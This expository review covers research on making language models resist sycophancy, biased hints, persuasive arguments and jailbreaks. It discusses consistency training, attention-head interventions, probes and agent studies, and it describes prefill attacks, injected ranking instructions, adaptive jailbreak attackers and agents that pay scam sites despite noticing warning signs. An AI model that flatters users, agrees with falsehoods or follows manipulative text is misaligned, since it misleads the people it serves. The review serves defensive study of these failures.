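Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to resist one source of bias, a user suggesting an answer. They then tested it on new sets of questions with that bias and eight others. For most of the biases, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. Training cut the effect of a suggested answer from 23 percentage points to 3, and the average effect of the other eight biases fell from 43 points to 27.

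The transfer ratio depends on how one counts the gain:

in percentage points: (43 − 27) ÷ (23 − 3) = 0.80

as a proportion of the original effect: 37% ÷ 86% = 0.43

The untrained biases started almost twice as strong, so there was more to remove. Some of the gain also had nothing to do with hints. When the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own answers to ordinary questions, the average for the eight other biases fell to 38 points.

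The average also combines very different results. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the model dropped 17% of its right answers, down from 50%, and the effect of a wrongly labelled example fell from 36 points to 10. But the effect of a written argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67 points to 59. This bias is the most like persuasion, since the argument gives the model reasons. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas the other hints only draw its attention to one option.

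Varied practice improved transfer. The researchers worded the training hints in dozens of ways, and when they used a single wording instead, the average reduction for untrained biases fell from 37% to 20%. Narrow practice may therefore explain some of the poor transfer of trained resistance.

### Four methods on the same data

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), a more recent comparison, found less transfer. It tested four kinds of consistency training on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Three of them train the model to keep something the same with and without a hint. BCT, the method of Chua and colleagues, does this for the model's output, ACT for its internal activations, and AttCT for how much attention it pays to each part of the question. The fourth, RMCT, uses reinforcement learning to make the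 model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

All four trained on suggested answers only. The test covered new questions with that hint and with five other kinds. The table shows how often a hint led a model to give up an answer it had got right without one, and the transfer ratios calculated from the unrounded rates:

| Model and method | Trained hint | Five new hints | Transfer ratio |
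|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 49% → 12% | 55% → 42% | 0.33 |
| Gemma, ACT | 49% → 24% | 55% → 48% | 0.27 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 49% → 26% | 55% → 49% | 0.26 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 49% → 9% | 55% → 28% | 0.66 |
| Llama, BCT | 56% → 35% | 42% → 42% | 0.00 |
| Llama, ACT | 56% → 24% | 42% → 33% | 0.30 |
| Llama, AttCT | 56% → 27% | 42% → 35% | 0.26 |
| Llama, RMCT | 56% → 4% | 42% → 19% | 0.45 |

Most of these ratios are close to those of the image classifiers tested on unfamiliar attacks. RMCT did best, but its result on Gemma came partly from a preference for option D that the model developed in training. The model chose D on 54% of questions without a hint, and a model that favours D will often ignore a hint towards another letter. After a correction for this preference, RMCT reduced the effect of new hints on Gemma only slightly more than BCT did.

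BCT again did worst on written arguments. It made both models more likely to follow them, raising the rate from 74% to 82% on Gemma and from 51% to 74% on Llama, while the other three methods lowered it. These results aren't directly comparable with those of the original BCT study, which trained a larger model to reason before answering, because Gemma and Llama gave only a letter here.

Moving the hint weakened the trained resistance more than rewording it did. Every training hint came before the question, and in that position the models resisted unfamiliar wordings about as well as familiar ones. When the same hints came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of their effect. Hints near the end are usually stronger to begin with, but that can't be the main reason. Among hints that were initially about equally strong in both positions, ACT on Llama removed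 82% of the effect when the hint came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them.

Training with hints in four different places improved BCT's protection against hints at the end of the prompt on both models, but on Llama it halved the protection against hints at the start.

Gupta and colleagues also tested hints that pointed to the right answer, which earlier evaluations of these methods had left out. On questions that a model had got wrong, training reduced the influence of right and wrong hints by about the same amount. In signal detection terms, the models had become stricter about accepting hints but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The researchers tried to fix this by using BCT targets that depended on whether the hint was right. Models trained this way lost less of their receptiveness to right hints, but they also resisted wrong hints less.

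### From flattery to jailbreaks

For consistency training, sycophancy and jailbreaks are similar problems, because in both, a model that behaves well when asked directly behaves badly once someone adds text around the request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models against each problem with BCT and ACT in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

In the sycophancy experiment, models were trained on three collections of questions and tested on a fourth. BCT raised the rate at which Gemma 3 4B avoided a user's wrong suggestion from 62.1% to 74.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already hard to sway, improved only from 86.0% to 89.2%. In a separate training run against jailbreaks, BCT cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of harmful requests. It also reduced the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered, in a set chosen to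 look harmful, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

The jailbreak tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar attacks, so they don't separately measure whether resistance transfers to new ones. Irpan and colleagues didn't report whether training a model against sycophancy made it harder to jailbreak, or whether training it against jailbreaks made it less sycophantic.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, ran that test on Gemma-3-27B, along with two other kinds of pressure. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement to help. In the frustration test, a user rejects the model's answers up to twenty times, and a judge model rates how distressed its replies sound, from 0 to 10. Lower numbers are better in every column:

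| Training | Sycophancy, as a share of the original | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Extra compliance from prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Sycophancy training removed 96% of the sycophancy but had almost no effect on jailbreaks. Jailbreak training didn't lower the success rate of jailbreaks at all, though it removed more than half of the sycophancy. The transfer ratio is therefore meaningless here, and the drop in sycophancy didn't come from a general ability to resist jailbreaks.

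Training against frustration made jailbreaks far more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to someone who wants a dangerous recipe. The right response to pressure depends on what the person is asking for, so a habit can do harm even if it transfers perfectly. Each row comes from one training method on one model, and the sycophancy row used a different method from the others, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

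The method also assumes that the answer a model gives without pressure is worth keeping. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same methods that suppressed reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring, amplified sycophancy. The sycophantic replies were already highly uniform, mostly praise and agreement, so training for consistency reinforced them.

### Practice through trial and error

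In BCT the model imitates answers it wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that this leads the model to memorise surface features of its examples. In their alternative, the model writes a new reply to the prompt containing the pressure. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the prompt without the pressure, then scores each word of the reply by how likely the copy would have been to write that word, so the model gets feedback on the mistakes it currently makes.

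Across three model families, models gave sycophantic answers to new questions an average of 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. For a harder test, on jailbreaks, the researchers held back 100 harmful requests and trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each finished defence. The models trained with the new method still withstood nearly 99% of the attacks.

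This is some of the best evidence that resistance can transfer to a new persuader. In Go, by contrast, programs trained to beat a finished defence usually succeeded. The attacker here was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a fixed amount of training, so a stronger attacker might have succeeded.

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers against an answer key. Each training question came with a claim that most people chose a certain option, and that option was correct exactly half the time. The model earned points for correct answers, with a bonus for resisting a wrong majority and a penalty for following it. It got no bonus for agreeing with a majority that was right. A model that always follows the majority, or always defies it, scores badly.

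Wang and colleagues report that training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy under misleading hints from 70.1% to 83.3%, and that its resistance extended to kinds of hint it had never met. But the model also became better at answering questions without any hint, from 66.2% to 80.8% on the validation set. A model that knows more will get more questions right whatever anyone tells it. Comparing its accuracy when a hint points to the right answer with its accuracy when the hint points to a wrong one removes most of this effect. A model that ignored the hint would have a gap of zero. These are the gaps on the 246 validation questions:

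| What pointed to an answer | Gap before training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| A claimed majority (trained) | 8.0 points | 9.6 points |
| A claimed authority | 9.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Distracting information | 32.9 points | 7.8 points |
| The order of the options | 51.3 points | 24.8 points |

By this measure, the model became much less sensitive to distraction and to the order of the options. It didn't become less sensitive to majorities, which it had trained on, or to authorities, which most resemble majorities. Chance may explain the small changes for those two. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data halved the gap for majorities to 4.0 points but more than doubled the gap for authorities, to 21.1. That fits the worry that imitation teaches a model to ignore one kind of hint and little else.

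### Learning the tactics of deception

Training on labelled tactics is closer to Davidson's proposal for detectors that recognise manipulation. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for Avalon, a game in which players on a secret "Evil" team try to pass as loyal. The experimenters know who is lying in the game, which solves the labelling problem.

Their collection contains 250 games written by language models, with five players each, two of them Evil. Its 37 tactics include cherry-picking, vague filler and reversing an accusation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to reason about each player's aims and name the two Evil ones. One version learned only from examples of such reasoning, and another also learned to label the tactics. They tested both on 25 new games of the same kind and on 20 games between people, which had six players and extra roles. The table shows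 how often the better-performing training scheme led each version to name exactly the right pair at the end:

| Version | New synthetic games | Games between people | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 24% → 64% | 40% → 40% | 0.00 |
| Reasoning and tactics | 48% → 72% | 20% → 35% | 0.63 |

The version that learned the tactics did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on the synthetic games, and better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the games between people, it beat the untrained model's score with the same prompt, but did not beat the 40% that the untrained model reached with the other version's prompt. Its ratio of 0.63 is very uncertain because, with 20 games, a single game changes the score by five percentage points, and the researchers trained this version only once.

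The detectors did better at spotting Evil players partway through the human games. Both versions improved by about 0.15 per round on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards naming the guilty and penalises naming the innocent. So the training carried over to human liars to some extent, though it often didn't produce the right final verdict.

Saad and colleagues didn't test the detectors outside Avalon. Unlike a detector in Avalon, a customer who suspects a telephone caller has no voting record to consult and can't assume that exactly two people are lying to her. Vigilance also requires deciding which of a suspect's claims to act on, which the detectors never had to do.

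### What each study held out

The studies differ in what they changed between training and testing. In the table, a blank cell means that the study didn't clearly test transfer of that kind:

| Study | Pressure | Topic | Tactic | Format | Persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Repeated arguments | | | | |
| Chua and colleagues | Hints | New | New | | |
| Irpan and colleagues | Hints, jailbreaks | New | | | |
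| Gupta and colleagues | Hints | | New | New | |
| Gautam and colleagues | Hints, jailbreaks, rejection | | New | New | |
| Han and colleagues | Hints, jailbreaks | | | | New |
| Wang and colleagues | Hints | New | New | | |
| Saad and colleagues | Deception in a game | | | New | New |

New questions or requests from a collection already used in training don't count as a new topic here. Persuasion-Balanced Training would add a row with new topics and a partly new format, because its training used trivia discussions and its tests also included a bare "Are you sure?".

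Nearly all the entries under "tactic" come from hints, which give a model no reasons to weigh. An experiment on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model uses, did hold out a persuasive tactic. None of the studies in the table trained a model to resist some kinds of argument and then tested it against others. Chua and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues tested written arguments only after training on hints, and BCT either helped little against those arguments or made things worse.

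Few studies have tested trained resistance against new persuaders. Fixed hints involve no persuader who can adapt, so the question only arises for jailbreaks, deception and argument. Han and colleagues trained new attackers for jailbreaks, and for deception, Saad and colleagues used people who had played without knowing about the detector. For argument about facts, the missing experiment would train a new persuader against a resister whose training is finished, letting the persuader search for whatever still works. It would also include good corrections, to measure whether the resister still accepts them.

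## What changes inside a model when it is persuaded

Appeals to logic, credibility and emotion may all change a model's answer by the same internal route. If they do, a defence placed on that route should work even against a kind of appeal it wasn't trained on. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced such a route in four small open models and then tested a defence against a kind of appeal left out of its training.

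### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The model picks its next token from the numbers at the last token, so information from earlier in the text can affect the answer only if it reaches that position. Components called attention heads move it there, and Llama-3 8B has 1,024 of them.

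A head gives each token it can draw on a weight, then copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Write r_i for the numbers at the position that receives the information and r_j for the numbers at the position it comes from. Then:

weight on j ∝ exp(r_iᵀ W r_j)

W is a grid of numbers that stays fixed after training, so a persuasive passage can redirect the head only by changing r_i or r_j.

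Activation patching shows which heads matter. Researchers run a model on the same question with and without a persuasive passage and record what each head adds. They then repeat the persuasive run, but replace one head's output with its output from the clean run. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head was carrying some of the passage's effect:

restoration = probability of the right answer with the patch − probability without it

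The replacement can go either way. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) used it both to suppress sycophancy and to induce it.

### From the passage to the wrong answer

Sun and colleagues used 489 factual questions with four options each. They paired each question with nine passages arguing for the same wrong option, three for each kind of appeal. In the clean version, a neutral sentence replaced the passage. The researchers instructed the models to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user, but the passages still made the models give up right answers in 34% (Gemma-3 12B) to 63% (OLMo-2 7B) of cases. For patching, the researchers kept only cases in which a model had clearly switched to the option the passage recommended.

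In Llama-3, patching one attention head in layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer by 47.3 percentage points, while patching the next most effective head raised it by 12.0. A single head also stood out in Gemma-3 and in OLMo-2, and two did in Qwen3 4B. Sun and colleagues call these "decision heads".

A decision head's outputs form four clusters, one for each option, and when persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the right option's cluster to the wrong one's. The tokens of each option already carry a code for that option, and the head copies the code of whichever option it attends to, so it doesn't seem to weigh evidence. Restoring only the Llama head's attention weights, with everything else left as it was in the persuasive run, recovered 42.1 of the 47.3 points. In the other models, attention alone accounted for about 70% to 87% of each head's effect.

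What moves the attention is mostly a single quantity. Although each token has thousands of numbers, the researchers found one direction, u, that largely determines which option a decision head favours:

score of an option = uᵀ r_j, measured at the option's tokens

The option with the highest score tends to get the most attention. When the researchers raised one option's score by eight standard deviations, the models chose it 56% to 90% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the change had no effect. An equally large change in a random direction did nothing. The experiment shows that a change this large can control the answer, but not that ordinary persuasion moves the score that far.

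Heads in earlier layers change the scores based on the passage. To find them, the researchers removed the recommended answer's name from each passage, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They then swapped the outputs of eight early heads between the two versions. In Llama-3, putting the original's outputs into the nameless version reproduced 72% of the difference in the right answer's probability. In Gemma-3 it reproduced only 12%, so the evidence for the early heads' role is weaker than the evidence for the decision heads.

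The early heads attend especially to names, but more than half of their attention to the passage goes to other words. Passages can also persuade without the name. When a passage said "the Father of History" instead of "Herodotus", for example, the model could still work out which option was meant. Across all questions, such rewording cut the passages' success rate from 47% to 34% in Llama-3 and from 54% to 27% in Qwen3. The same decision heads still had the largest effects, so matching names cannot be the whole explanation.

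### A small correction

Before a head sets its attention weights, it turns the numbers h at each token into a shorter list called a key, using a fixed grid W_K. Sun and colleagues left the model unchanged apart from a small addition to the decision heads' keys:

new key = W_K h + B(Aᵀh)

Aᵀ extracts just two numbers from h, and B turns them into an adjustment to the key. Training on passages with known right answers chose A and B so that attention moved towards the right option and away from the recommended one. It also penalised changes to the model's answers on clean questions. These are the results on new questions:

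| Model | Accuracy under persuasion | Decisions kept on clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.7% → 75.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.6% → 79.9% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.8% → 90.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.4% → 75.1% | 95.2% |

Accuracy rose by 12.3 to 41.3 points. The same training applied to randomly chosen heads added less than one point, so the location of the correction matters. Reversing the correction's sign lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points, which means anyone who can edit these heads could also use the method to make a model easier to persuade.

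Such a small change can work because the persuaded model still holds useful information about the options. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to distinguish the right option's tokens from the recommended option's tokens. It classified 81% to 90% of tokens correctly on new questions. But the passages always recommended a wrong option, so the probe might partly detect which option the passage supported. For the same reason, the correction could steer the model away from any recommendation, including a good one.

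It was also less precise on a different task. The models chose the best of four web pages for a search query, and one page contained an instruction to rank it first. A correction trained for this task reduced how often the models chose that page by 29 to 47 percentage points. But when no page contained such an instruction, the corrected models kept only 68% to 82% of their original choices.

### Withholding one kind of appeal

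The most direct test of transfer used the factual questions again. For each model, Sun and colleagues trained three new corrections, each on two kinds of appeal, and tested them on the third. They also kept the withheld kind out of the decision about which version of the correction to use. All test questions were new, so the comparison isolates the change of tactic. The table gives the transfer ratios, with gains in percentage points of accuracy:

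| Model | Credibility withheld | Emotion withheld | Logic withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6 ÷ 23.8 = 1.03 | 16.7 ÷ 27.4 = 0.61 | 24.6 ÷ 18.3 = 1.34 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 14.2 ÷ 11.0 = 1.29 | 12.1 ÷ 14.5 = 0.83 | 8.5 ÷ 11.0 = 0.77 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 34.5 ÷ 43.5 = 0.79 | 44.0 ÷ 45.2 = 0.97 | 45.2 ÷ 38.7 = 1.17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.4 ÷ 21.4 = 1.00 | 23.0 ÷ 23.8 = 0.97 | 19.8 ÷ 23.4 = 0.85 |

All twelve corrections helped against the kind of appeal withheld from them, by 8.5 to 45.2 points, and the transfer ratios average 0.97. The individual ratios are imprecise because each test used only a few dozen questions. For example, the 95% interval for Llama-3's gain with credibility withheld runs from 13.5 to 35.7 points. Of the twelve differences between gains on withheld and familiar appeals, only the shortfall for Llama-3 with emotion withheld has an interval that excludes zero, and one such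 result in twelve could easily be chance.

This is the strongest evidence so far that resistance to argument can extend beyond the tactics used in training. On average, the correction transferred better than consistency training transferred to new kinds of hint, and about as well as the insider's skill at misleading a group transferred to new subjects.

However, the tactics weren't entirely new, because all the passages came from one collection, appeared just before the answer options and recommended one of them. A correction that acts where the model selects an option may not depend much on how the passage argues for that option. The result might not hold for fine-tuning a whole model, because that can also change parts that respond to particular wording.

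No persuader adapted to the correction, either. An attacker could search for passages that still raise the wrong option's score, or that change the answer through other heads, much as new adversaries got past KataGo's defences. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters and answered with a single letter. It is unknown whether the same heads control what a model writes in an open conversation.

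### The same heads carry honest updating

The decision heads also help a model change its answer when it gets relevant new facts, as it should. Sun and colleagues tested this with BBQ, a collection of questions about social bias. Each question comes in two versions. One gives too little information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other adds the missing facts, which point to one of two specific answers. For each model, the researchers chose 500 pairs in which it answered both versions correctly.

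They then patched in the opposite direction, putting a head's output from the informed run into the uninformed one. Llama-3's decision head had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads and made the model switch to the answer supported by the facts in 44.6% of pairs. Gemma-3's also ranked first, with 47.4%, and OLMo-2's ranked second, with 40.4%. Qwen3's two heads ranked first and third, but they changed the answer in only 6.0% and 1.4% of pairs, because the model's preference for "cannot be determined" was usually too strong for one head to overcome.

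So the decision heads respond to context in general, and persuasion works through that response. Making them less responsive could prevent mistakes but also make the model less receptive to good evidence. The corrected models kept 95% of their decisions on clean questions, but those questions contain no new evidence to accept, so this result doesn't show whether the models are still receptive. Sun and colleagues report no test of the corrected models on BBQ, or on passages that argue for the right answer. The correction may therefore have made the models better at telling good evidence from bad, or only less willing to accept evidence of any kind.

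### Opinions and bare doubt

Some forms of pressure act through partly different attention heads. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for early heads that carry a user's stated opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user objected after the model had answered, or when the user described the answer without naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", only four did. Some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer instead of promoting a new one.

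A defence fitted to the early heads that carry opinions would therefore miss much of the effect of bare doubt. A defence fitted to later heads might cover both, since opinions and bare doubt could act through the same later heads, but Chen and colleagues compared only the early ones.

They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with the version from before its developers trained it to follow instructions. The effect of the ten strongest opinion heads more than doubled after that training, while the effect of the heads that retrieve the answer barely changed. This fits the concern that developers' training makes models more compliant, but the result comes from a single pair of models and doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

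Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tried to protect models against bare doubt. They trained probes on TruthfulQA to predict when a model would abandon a right answer, then shifted the outputs of selected heads in the opposite direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of right answers abandoned fell from 51.7% to 25.0% on TruthfulQA. On two other collections it fell much less, from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC:

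transfer ratio on MMLU = 5.1 ÷ 26.7 = 0.19

transfer ratio on ARC = 6.7 ÷ 26.7 = 0.25

A change made directly to attention heads can thus transfer poorly from one collection of questions to another. The withheld-appeal test didn't examine this kind of transfer. Some of the original gain wasn't specific to sycophancy, because shifting the heads in a random direction lowered the TruthfulQA figure to 42.7%. In Gemma-3-4B the ratios were 1.21 and 0.14, but they are less informative because the gain on TruthfulQA was only 6.3 points.

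### Whether the right answer survives

If persuasion wiped out a model's knowledge of the right answer, redirecting its attention would do little good. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, argue that something like this happens when a physician suggests a wrong answer to a medical question. Using prompts without a hint, they trained probes to read the right answer from the model's activations at the last token. On questions where the hint changed Gemma-2-9B's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers.

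Random guessing would score 25%, so the probes must have been detecting the suggested answer instead. This shows that the wrong answer replaced the right one at the last token, but the right answer could still be represented elsewhere. In one example, Gemma-2 reasoned correctly about a diabetes case, then chose an option that contradicted its reasoning.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides further evidence that models keep relevant knowledge when they are persuaded. Across twelve models with up to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads that respond to a false statement also respond when a user states a false belief and the model agrees. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. At least in that model,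 the shared heads help it resist pressure to agree.

### Probes on persuasive conversations

Probes can also track persuasion through a conversation. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (*How Do LLMs Persuade?*, 2025) ran conversations between other parties through Llama-3.2-3B and trained probes on its activations. Separate probes estimated whether the persuader was succeeding, which kind of appeal it was using, and the target's personality. Each probe needed only about 100 training examples of each type, all written by GPT-4o.

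The success probe's ability to detect persuasion carried over to some extent from conversations written by models to human ones in which one person asked another to give to charity. In the human conversations, it worked best around the middle, where people usually said whether they would donate. In the model-written ones, it worked best in the last turn or two, because the simulated targets tended to stay sceptical until then.

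The other probes are harder to assess. The probe that identifies appeals matched GPT-4.1-Nano's labels more closely than Llama's answers did when it was asked directly, but people and models often disagree about which appeal a message uses. No method was consistently best at estimating personality.

The success probe was sometimes wrong. In one conversation, its estimate dropped when the target refused to donate, then rose again when the target and the persuader exchanged friendly goodbyes, apparently because it had learned to treat a pleasant tone as a sign of agreement. Even a perfect probe would detect only that someone had been persuaded, and a target also needs to know whether the argument was sound.

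## Why models follow advice that they themselves judge to be bad

A model that can tell good advice from bad may still follow both. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested this on six recent models in *Under the Influence*. The models generally rated bad advice as bad when the researchers asked, but following it reduced their successes by more than half.

The October 2026 version of the study uses three tasks. In the first, an agent follows links between websites to find a safe download of a video game demo. Some of the websites are copied from real scam and virus pages. In the second, the agent picks the best of four second-hand listings while avoiding offers that are too good to be true. In the third, it decides which of four proposed changes to merge into a program while avoiding dangerous code.

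GPT-5 plays the adviser and knows the right answer. Before each choice it writes a sentence or two of reasons, either for the right option or for a wrong one. In a task about a 1969 Chevrolet Camaro, the helpful adviser pointed to $35,000 of recent work on one car and warned that another was suspiciously cheap. The malicious adviser recommended the cheap one because it cost half as much. The agents know only that the recommendation comes from another player. The last two columns of the table give the models' average ratings of the recommended actions, on a scale from −1 to +1:

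| Model | No adviser | Bad advice | Good advice | Rating of bad advice | Rating of good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 83.3% | −0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.9% | 23.3% | 88.3% | −0.39 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.3% | 25.0% | 100% | −0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74.4% | 46.7% | 100% | −0.65 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.7% | 28.3% | 100% | −0.49 | 0.43 |
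| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.7% | 30.0% | 75.0% | −0.17 | 0.49 |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9 points. On the listings, agents with a malicious adviser chose correctly 21.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Being good at a task gave little protection against malicious advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between success without an adviser and success under malicious advice was 0.28 (p = 0.25). It would be slightly negative without one result, in which Gemini found the safe download every time on its own and 75% of the time under malicious advice. But the six models were about equally good to begin with, so the study had little chance of detecting a link between general ability and resistance to bad advice.

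### What the ratings show

The average rating was −0.47 for bad advice and 0.54 for good advice, and all six models rated the good advice clearly higher. So a general inability to recognise bad options can't explain the results.

The ratings don't prove that a model knew the advice was bad at the moment it complied. The models rated the recommended action by itself, which is easier than judging it alongside a persuasive argument. The averages could also include some bad recommendations that a model rated highly and then followed. The models were less sure about downloads, where even good advice received an average rating of only 0.05.

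Deferring to an adviser can also be reasonable. An agent that succeeds 71% of the time on its own should give some weight to an adviser who might know more, even when the advice looks wrong. Nobody had told these agents that the adviser might be hostile. When the researchers warned the agents that the recommendation could be manipulative and told them to follow it only if they believed it was right, success under malicious advice rose by 18.1 points but remained 22.5 points below the level without an adviser.

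### The first version of the study

The February 2026 version also measured persuasion. Five older models played both adviser and player in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. A planning program gave the advisers the solution, which separated their skill at persuading from their skill at the puzzle.

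Robinson and colleagues gave each player a vigilance score. A player gains a point when it solves a puzzle despite bad advice, or when it gets good advice and solves a puzzle it couldn't solve alone. It loses a point when it gets bad advice and fails a puzzle it could solve alone, or when it fails despite good advice. The researchers divided the total by the number of trials in which the advice could have made a difference.

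GPT-5 was both the most persuasive malicious adviser and the most vigilant player, with a vigilance score of 0.76. Grok 4 Fast solved 98% of the puzzles alone but had the lowest vigilance score, −0.42. However, GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone, so good advice could not help it, and its score measures only resistance to bad advice.

Warning the players raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.03 to 0.63, but DeepSeek R1's only from 0.16 to 0.18. Gemini could evidently resist once it had a reason to, whereas DeepSeek either couldn't judge the advice or didn't act on its judgement. This version of the study had no ratings to distinguish these two explanations.

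Players wrote more reasoning than they had without an adviser when they solved a puzzle despite malicious advice, and less when the advice made them fail a puzzle they could otherwise solve. The players that failed may have accepted the adviser's plan instead of working out their own. Following a plan may also take less writing, whatever the reason for following it.

### Suspicion without action

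Agents also complete scams they have noticed, even when no adviser is pushing them. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and, for comparison, 53 legitimate ones. It gave agents ordinary requests, such as booking a rental, and placed a sign of fraud where the agent would see it before the final step. One agent questioned a $150 deposit that went to a private owner and wouldn't count towards the rent, then paid it.

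The six models fell for 11% to 35% of the scams. In 45% of those cases, the model mentioned a specific risk on the site before going ahead. When asked directly whether a site was legitimate, the same models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what changes between asking models about a site and having them act on it. Here, a model accepts a site if it calls the site legitimate or completes a purchase there. When asked, the models accepted about 96% of legitimate sites and 3% of scams. While carrying out tasks, they accepted 98% of legitimate sites and 22% of scams. They were therefore somewhat worse at telling the sites apart during tasks (discrimination, d′, fell from about 3.6 to 2.9) and much more inclined to accept them (bias, c, fell from near 0 to about −0.7).

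Agents may follow advice they judge to be bad because they read the user's request as permission to continue. Of the deceived agents that expressed concern, 90% cited the request as a reason to continue, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often argued that the same request didn't authorise the website's terms. These explanations may not be the real causes. But a belief that no real money was at stake probably wasn't the main cause, because telling agents that payments were real and irreversible reduced deception by only one point.

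*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found something similar with dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Agents that recognised a dark pattern often didn't avoid it if doing so took extra steps. They also avoided many dark patterns without showing any sign of recognising them. Recognition may therefore not be enough for resistance, and it may not always be necessary.

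### Taking the speaker's motives into account

A target can also judge advice by asking what the speaker stands to gain. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this.

In one experiment, two players estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots a picture contained. The second player then saw either advice from the first player or the first player's secretly observed answer. As the second player, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates less towards the advice, which the first player might have chosen to mislead them, than towards the secretly observed answer. They also moved their estimates less when the players were competing.

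The second experiment compared models with a mathematical account of how a careful listener should respond. It assumes that a speaker chooses words according to:

value to the speaker = λ × listener's outcome + (1 − λ) × speaker's own outcome

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). If a listener knows that a selfish salesman earns the same commission on every product he recommends, she should learn almost nothing from his praise.

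The models judged recommendations from people who differed in trustworthiness and in how much they would earn. The researchers then fed each model's own ratings of trust and incentives into the formula and compared its output with how much the recommendation had influenced the model. The correlation was 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models without built-in reasoning, 0.33 to 0.72 for three reasoning models, and 0.29 to 0.61 for three small models.

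The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. The correlation for three of the large models fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to between 0.03 and 0.31. Results were usually worse for longer segments, which suggests that other details distracted the models from the motive.

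This is poor transfer to a new format, although nobody had trained the models specifically for the first one. The low correlations may overstate the failure, because a model that gives nearly every product the same suitably sceptical rating will still have a correlation close to zero. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether a habit of checking transfers

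If a target already has the knowledge it needs, it may lack the disposition to check advice and act on the result. That disposition could transfer more easily than knowledge of tactics. Learning to recognise fake experts teaches a target nothing about false urgency, but asking "would I do this if nobody had recommended it?" helps it resist both.

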